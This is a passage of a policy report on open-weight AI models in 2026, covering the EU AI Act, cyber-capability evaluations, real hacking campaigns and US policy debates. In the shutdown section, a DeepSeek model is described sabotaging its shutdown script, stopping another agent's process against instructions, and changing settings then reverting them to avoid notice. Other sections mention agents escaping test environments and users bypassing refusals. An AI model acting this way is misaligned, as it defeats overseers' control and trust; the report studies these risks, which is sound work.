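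The developer also cannot make money from access to the model. Charging businesses while giving academics free access counts as monetisation, and so does offering the model only on a website that carries advertisements. Requiring users to provide personal data generally counts too, unless the developer needs the data only for security. Optional paid services are allowed, which appears to protect the common practice of publishing weights and also selling a hosted version.

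Anyone who modifies a model may become responsible for it if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently do. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so people who post the resulting versions on Hugging Face would normally fall outside the rule, even though their change may affect the risk more than any other.

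### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The case for the exemption is weaker above that threshold. Below it, the exemption mostly lifts duties to provide information, some of which an open release provides anyway. The Article 55 duties for systemic-risk models are meant to prevent harm, and publishing a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous. Under the guidelines, an open licence is not sufficient to exempt a systemic-risk model.

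A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a model that qualified in 2025 might not qualify if released two years later. But a developer cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses.

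The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power matters to open-weight developers because DeepSeek trained R1 with about a third of the threshold compute. A small model distilled from a very large one, meaning trained on its outputs, could also be highly capable and stay under the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers count the compute they spend generating private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

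Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the four duties that Article 55 adds. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. The list does not include a duty to keep the weights private.

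### How the Code of Practice handles an open release

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapter on safety by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four systemic risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine:

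- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the developer defines measurable levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, with a safety margin. If not, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

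These provisions apply to both open and closed models, but several are much harder to meet for open ones. Under the Code, a model's risks include those from versions with few or no safeguards. The safety margin must allow for people disabling the safeguards. The safeguards must withstand attack by fine-tuning and suit the way the developer plans to release the model. Filtering requests and answers, one of the Code's examples, would hardly meet these requirements for weights that anyone can run at home. Giving access through a hosted service first and publishing the weights later, if at all, is another of its examples and would meet them at least for a while.

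Since publication ends direct monitoring, the Code suggests other ways to track a model, such as searching public forums, software repositories and known malware. Özcan and colleagues describe the Code as relying instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. The developer's duty to guard the weights against theft ends when it publishes them. The duty also does not apply to a closed model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from such a model, but the exemption means that each strong open release can lower the required protection for closed models, much as the Biden administration's export rule would have done.

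Like SB 1047, the Code comes close to prohibiting an open release when refusal training alone suppresses a dangerous ability. But the developer sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk and needs no one's approval to release the model. It must give its safety framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the day of release, though the AI Office may allow another 15 business days for the full version if the developer supplies a shorter one at once. Officials could therefore first read the report after thousands of people already have the weights.

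The European Commission lists Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM, all of which have published open-weight models, as signatories to the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The developers of many of the strongest open-weight models have therefore made no commitment under the Code. They must still obey the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how their measures compare with the Code's. It has warned that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

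### What the Commission can demand, and what "recall" could mean

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, demand corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Evaluation is the only Commission power that is easier to use on open-weight models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their closed models. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement. The Commission can download and test an open-weight model itself, if it has the hardware and staff.

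The corrective measures include restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model. These terms come from European product law, where they apply to goods such as toasters. The AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The definitions mention only systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but the Commission would presumably interpret its power over models the same way.

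A developer can withdraw an open-weight model to some extent, by deleting its download page and shutting down its own hosted service. It cannot recall the model in the ordinary sense, because it does not control the copies others have downloaded. If ordered to recall the model, the developer could at most warn the public and ask known customers and hosting providers to stop using it.

The Commission would do better to act before the release, and the Act gives it a chance to. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may happen before training begins. The AI Office could then have months to ask questions. But the notification concerns the amount of computation, and neither the developer nor the Commission will know at that point what the model can do.

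### A foreign model at twice the threshold

Suppose a company with no office in Europe plans an open-weight model that will take 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the guidelines, it should estimate this figure before the main training run, with an error of up to 30% allowed. Even 30% below the estimate, training would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company intends to offer the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also appoint a representative in the EU before release, because the open-source exemption from that duty no longer applies.

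The company then posts the weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them. In the Commission's view, this places the model on the European market. It doesn't matter that the model is free, but the release must be part of a commercial activity, which might exclude some academic releases. The company, not Hugging Face, is responsible for the model. A German business that builds a chatbot on the model is responsible for the chatbot. Someone who retrains the model with more than about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the original amount, would probably become responsible for the new version and have to notify the Commission too.

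The company might argue that its model is not among the most advanced. By late 2026 this could be a good argument for a model of this size, but the duties continue unless the Commission accepts it. The company could also release the model under a licence that clearly excludes the EU. Meta did something similar in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 models that process images, whose licence gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. Under such a licence, responsibility would pass to any business that put the model into a product for Europeans anyway. That business would have to meet duties designed for the company that trained the model, perhaps without knowing how the model was trained.

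If the company ignores all this, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company for failing to notify. It can also fine the company for ignoring a request for information or failing to carry out a corrective measure. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which European companies that build on the model can file complaints. A company with European customers or assets has good reason to respond, but one with neither may decide not to pay, and the Commission would have trouble collecting the money abroad. Anyone who had already copied the weights, including people in Europe, would still have them.

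A developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 get this extra time, but OpenAI's gpt-oss does not, because it came out three days after the cut-off. The Commission counts everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, so later versions of an old model may also get the extra time. A model from a new run begun after the cut-off, like the one in this example, does not.

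### Enforcement up to December 2026

So far the Commission has sent letters requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), dates the first formal ones to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, and says each was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor talked informally with the AI Office about complying.

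The Commission has not named the companies that received its letters, so no open-weight developer is publicly known to be among them, but some very likely are. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. The missing training summaries also suggest that some open-weight developers received letters, because open-source developers must still publish these summaries. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq says the letters to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, the Commission may have asked the Chinese companies only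 about those two subjects.

A request for information is a preliminary step and does not imply that a company broke the law. No fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under these powers was publicly known by early December. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. That is true of a company's hosted service, but an order would have less effect on an open-weight model that other firms already run.

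### Too strict for Europeans, too weak for everyone else

Some critics complain that the rules discourage open development in Europe. When Meta refused to sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and stunt the companies that build on them. A small European lab might also hesitate to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or might keep the model closed so that the lab can continue to adjust the safeguards.

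The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter, which sets out the heavier duties, as relevant to only a small number of developers of the most advanced models. Small firms may submit less detailed reports, and the guidelines promise special consideration for developers releasing their first systemic-risk model. Mistral, the European company with the most to lose, signed the Code. Its models trail the leading American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but the centre blames shortages of computing power, engineers and investment, along with fragmented European markets. Europe hosts about 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% for the United States. Those handicaps would exist without the Act. It is hard to tell whether the Act adds much to them, since nobody knows how many models European developers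 would otherwise have published. The Act is also meant to discourage the publication of models that could help someone make a weapon after a user strips their safeguards.

The opposite complaint is that the Act burdens the companies it can reach, while the most capable open-weight models come from elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models comparable to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without publishing similar safety tests. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to invest in defences against misuse of models it does not control, which assumes that regulation will not keep such models out.

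Defenders of the Act can reply that it applies to any developer who supplies the European market, wherever the developer is based, and that the Commission wrote to Chinese companies, among others. Europe is a large market, so a company that hopes to sell hosting or other services there has a reason to cooperate. That reason is stronger for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing in Europe, than for a lab that only posts weights online. How well the Act works will depend on what the Commission does when a developer refuses to cooperate, and no such case has yet become public.

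## 2026: what open-weight models were shown to be able to do

Governments that were waiting for evidence about open-weight models got much more of it in 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, which researchers can study on simulated networks without harming anyone. Far less of it concerns biological weapons. Closed models caused some of the year's worst incidents.

### How far open models trail in hacking

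The most careful comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models. The institute picked these two because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

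The researchers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

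The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack without human help. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens in each.

The researchers calculated the lag by finding a closed model that had done about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases.

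| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
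| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row does not fit that summary, because DeepSeek's model did worse at hacking than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the frontier. But an attacker can choose the best open model available, so GLM-5.2 matters most for policy.

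UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model that gets stuck halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at keeping track of a long job. The ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company. But the researchers did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, and they think their results slightly underestimate what those models can do. They also warn that the results cannot be extended to other subjects, such as biology.

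The biggest limitation of measuring the lag in months is that it does not show how much better the closed models are. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it matched the closed models of February on the narrow tasks, but those models were no longer the best. In April, two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, and that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest American closed models.

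Safeguards barely affected the British tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a finished program functions, and the testers got around this by asking again. Criminals noticed the same weakness in GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get the model to help with hacking. Some had gotten it to explain how to bypass its own limits.

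The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Why another estimate gives four months

Epoch AI also measures how far open models trail, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability, and averages the lag over several months of releases. UK AISI compared two particular models on one subject, so Epoch AI's figure does little to confirm the lower British one.

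Open models seem to have slipped back slightly in general ability while they were catching up in hacking, though the changes are small and may not mean much. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the general lag at three months and about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it estimated four months and 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag for cybersecurity alone, putting the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. The lag varies by subject, and was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

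Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look very strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. This could explain why they do worse on long attacks than on short tasks. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark is not a neutral judge, but the British results fit his suggestion. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known benchmarks, which would make the lag on those look shorter than it is.

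These estimates give the length of what NTIA called the runway. If the lag stays between four and seven months, open models should match the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that GLM-5.3 did not match them when it came out in August. A lag of six to seven months would put it level with the closed models of January or February, before the April jump.

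### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the model that prompted officials in Washington to consider restrictions, as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. This gave governments the kind of warning they had wanted, but only four days before the weights were due.

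One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not reach the last and most dangerous stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for an average of 20.

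UK AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, where it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directs it to and it already has access to the network.

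With one success in only ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may not get ten tries, because a failed one can alert the victim. The best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

The institutes call their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is the right way to compare abilities, but the public versions of those models have safeguards. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for, so some criminals will find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses their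 requests.

Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in July and earlier. The institutes' joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, does not report that Kimi K3 did so.

Hackers may not be using Kimi K3 much. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving the model, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's researchers believe it is too expensive for hackers to run.

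### Attacks on browsers before the update arrives

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published scores that seemed to match those of the best closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two did better than GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was worried enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies examined the model.

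These are the developer's own figures, and they are hard to reconcile with the six- to seven-month lag that Epoch AI calculated. Part of the reason may be that CyberGym covers only one step of an attack, finding a flaw, and doesn't test whether a model can write a program that exploits it.

Epoch AI tested that second step in October, using security fixes for Firefox. The browser is open-source, so its developers publish the code for a fix before users receive it in an update. Anyone who reads the code can try to work out which flaw it repairs and then attack browsers that still have it. Until recently this took rare expertise. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, and the victim would have to click only once.

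Closed models could do similar things earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. The two tests differed, so their results can't be used to rank the models. The Epoch AI result shows that people can now download a model with this ability, and no company can monitor what they do with it. Browser makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which would help against both open and closed models.

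### The DeepSeek model that disabled its shutdown script

Another worry is that a model might resist its user's control. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the results of 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the best-known one. The researchers gave the model a series of math problems to solve on a simulated Linux computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. It could accept this or change the script and carry on.

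When Fangcun's researchers gave the model only the warning, it disabled the script in 39% of trials. When they also told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2.56%. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and did not treat the warning as an order to stop. The researchers cautioned that the result does not show that the model consciously wanted to avoid being switched off.

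The researchers also saw behaviour that is harder to explain by an unclear instruction. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although they had told it not to interfere. In others, it changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back, so someone who checked only at the end might not notice.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The article also reports that Fangcun found the model safer in several respects than earlier versions of DeepSeek V4.

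The experiment provides little evidence about open weights in particular. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and did not need a copy of the weights. Palisade Research, an American group, had also already seen closed OpenAI models sabotage shutdown scripts in 2025.

### Attacks in fourteen countries

Tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone uses it to cause harm. The clearest report of real attacks came on 29 October from CrowdStrike, an American security company. It said that a hacking group it calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets listed in the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* include foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such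 as defence, nuclear technology and finance.

The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed what the hackers did after breaking into nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) also relays a larger figure of about 140, which includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers had got in.

The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools. ARTEX divides an intrusion into tasks, assigns them to several AI agents and keeps a shared record of what they find. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* says the hackers ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person remained in charge and typed instructions in Mandarin, such as to extract administrators' passwords.

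CrowdStrike attributes the campaign's speed and breadth to this combination. Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. When one approach failed, the agents switched to another, and they could work on many targets at once.

It is much less clear what would have happened without DeepSeek. VAPOR PANDA has been attacking governments and companies since 2021, and CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI for this before. The group would probably still have attacked some of the same targets, but fewer overall and more slowly. It could also have used a different model, since ARTEX's documentation suggests that the program also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In that case, the American companies would have had a chance to detect the attacks and close the accounts.

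DeepSeek would also have been much cheaper than Claude Opus. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. At the advertised prices UK AISI used for its cost comparison, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus, so the intrusion would cost about $17 with the former and $1,190 with the latter. The estimate is crude, because the mix of input and output differs and CrowdStrike's findings do not establish which DeepSeek model the group used. Two hundred such intrusions would cost about $3,300 with DeepSeek and $240,000 with Claude Opus, which a government could afford but a small criminal gang might not.

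It is also unclear whether the open weights mattered. The hackers may have run their own copy of the model, or they may have paid for DeepSeek's hosted service. If they used the service, a closed DeepSeek model with equally weak safeguards would have served them just as well. DeepSeek could also have cut off their access, which nobody could have done if they were running their own copy.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to take back open-source software. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, along with a commercial edition.

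The security firm TeamT5 also says that hacking groups linked to the Chinese government have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet addresses. The increase may have other causes, and the firm could not always tell which model the hackers had used. Its researchers think DeepSeek is popular because it is cheap, easy to customise and has weak safeguards. Only the ease of customisation depends on open weights, although they also let competing companies host the model, which may help keep the price down.

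The same hackers also use American closed models. TeamT5 found that one group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese company's systems. Another firm, CyCraft, caught a seller of hacking tools using ChatGPT to help decrypt messages stolen from a Western think tank. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which the hackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro for the reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the commands.

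Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against hackers and so have an interest in making the threat look large. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in only part of October, but some of the increase may be because it looked harder. Rohit Nambiar, a researcher at Google, said there was still no evidence of hacking without a human in control.

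### Closed models and the defenders' case

The largest known cases of AI agents hacking without human direction were accidents caused by closed models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

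Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says his company's use of GLM-5.2 against the attack proves that open models protect people, and argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI calls this an exaggeration in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that an extortion gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

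Both have a point, depending on who is defending. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, so it could use a strong model as soon as the attack came, but most hospitals could not. Tools built by others may narrow this gap. For example, Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for flaws.

Closed developers could give verified defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, so the guardrails that blocked Hugging Face's staff need not block every victim. This would weaken the case for using open models in emergencies, though a victim would have to get approval before the attack began.

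### Biology

The evidence is much weaker for biological weapons, the danger people mention most often when calling for restrictions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that frontier models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. The best models were closed. Open models usually follow within a year, so some can probably do the same by now, but this is an inference from the general lag.

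Good answers may also be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

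The trial is the best available evidence against the idea that AI already lets novices make biological weapons, but it is not strong evidence about the models of late 2026, because the participants used models from the middle of 2025. So few people finished in either group that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. It does not show how much a model would help someone with some training, or what would happen if somebody deliberately trained an open-weight model on virology. Nobody is known to have run a comparable trial with the newest open models.

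### Which dangers have appeared

Governments can now find proof that open-weight models are dangerous in hacking. Researchers have shown that these models can write working attacks on a widely used browser and, occasionally, take over a small simulated company. CrowdStrike has documented a group using a DeepSeek model against foreign ministries and telecommunications companies. These abilities are close to the "serious" capability that the forecast of restrictions requires, but nobody has tied an open-weight model to the kind of damage that Scott Alexander expects to cause a panic.

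Two further dangers are still inferences: that open models will soon match the closed models of April 2026 in hacking, and that they can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The shutdown experiments show that a model can ignore its user's wishes in a test, but not that an open-weight model has escaped anyone's control outside a test.

The main dispute is over how much of the harm comes from publishing the weights. Hackers also use closed models, and they often choose DeepSeek for its price and weak safeguards, which a closed model could share. No security company has published a case showing what a group like VAPOR PANDA does after a hosting provider cuts it off. The open weights would have made a difference if the group carried on with its own copy, but not much of one if it moved to another company's service.

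## The United States in 2026: restrictions considered and set aside

By the summer of 2026, American officials had reason to worry about both closed and open-weight models. They made one company shut down two closed models, one of them for 18 days. They also spent several weeks debating restrictions on open-weight models from China, then dropped the idea.

### A voluntary review and a forced shutdown

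In April Anthropic warned that its closed model Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in software, and it strictly limited who could use it. The Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to the industry then fought over who should regulate such models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI*. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but pulled back because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

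Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The draft he rejected had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review on that ground.

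Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those working in the United States, from using its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Five Democratic senators recount the episode in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new model GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

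The order is the best evidence from 2026 that the American government will act quickly when it thinks a model is dangerous. The government found a legal power, used it within days of promising a voluntary system, and accepted a large cost to an American company. But the order worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. The reason for the order also counts against open-weight models. Officials acted because someone had found one way around a closed model's safeguards, and anyone with some skill can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether.

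The shutdown also made open models more attractive. The senators note that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled afterwards, and they warn that customers who cannot rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises it from outside, similarly warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for beating China.

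### The options officials discussed in July

American technology shares fell after Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to revive measures they had failed to get through in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered a public warning about Chinese labs. The White House had considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.

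Officials who disliked regulation had blocked all of these restrictions. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials most worried about national security had gained influence.

Axios does not name any of its sources for this account of 2025, and most of what is known about the discussions in July also comes from unnamed people. The New York Times cited more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated the options with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Five of them listed sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. One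 of Axios' sources expected slower pressure instead, through procurement rules, threats to blacklist labs and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a post by Bessent saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' distillation amounted to theft.

| Measure | Whom it would have bound | What would have triggered it |
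|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or the Entity List | Companies that deal with a listed lab | Theft through distillation, in Bessent's version |
| Ban on cloud business | American cloud companies | Doing business with a Chinese maker of open models |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | A security breach |
| Procurement rules | Federal agencies, and perhaps their contractors | Use of a model from a forbidden source |
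| Public warning | Nobody | Threats from Chinese labs |

None of these measures, as reported, depended on testing what a model could do, and none would have directly forbidden developers to publish weights. They might not have kept Americans from using the models either. Axios says that putting a company on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But the Commerce Department put Z.ai on that list in January 2025, and Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July 2026.

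### The case against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He said ordinary distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper models, is vital to open innovation, but he objected to covert, large-scale distillation to copy a competitor's technology.

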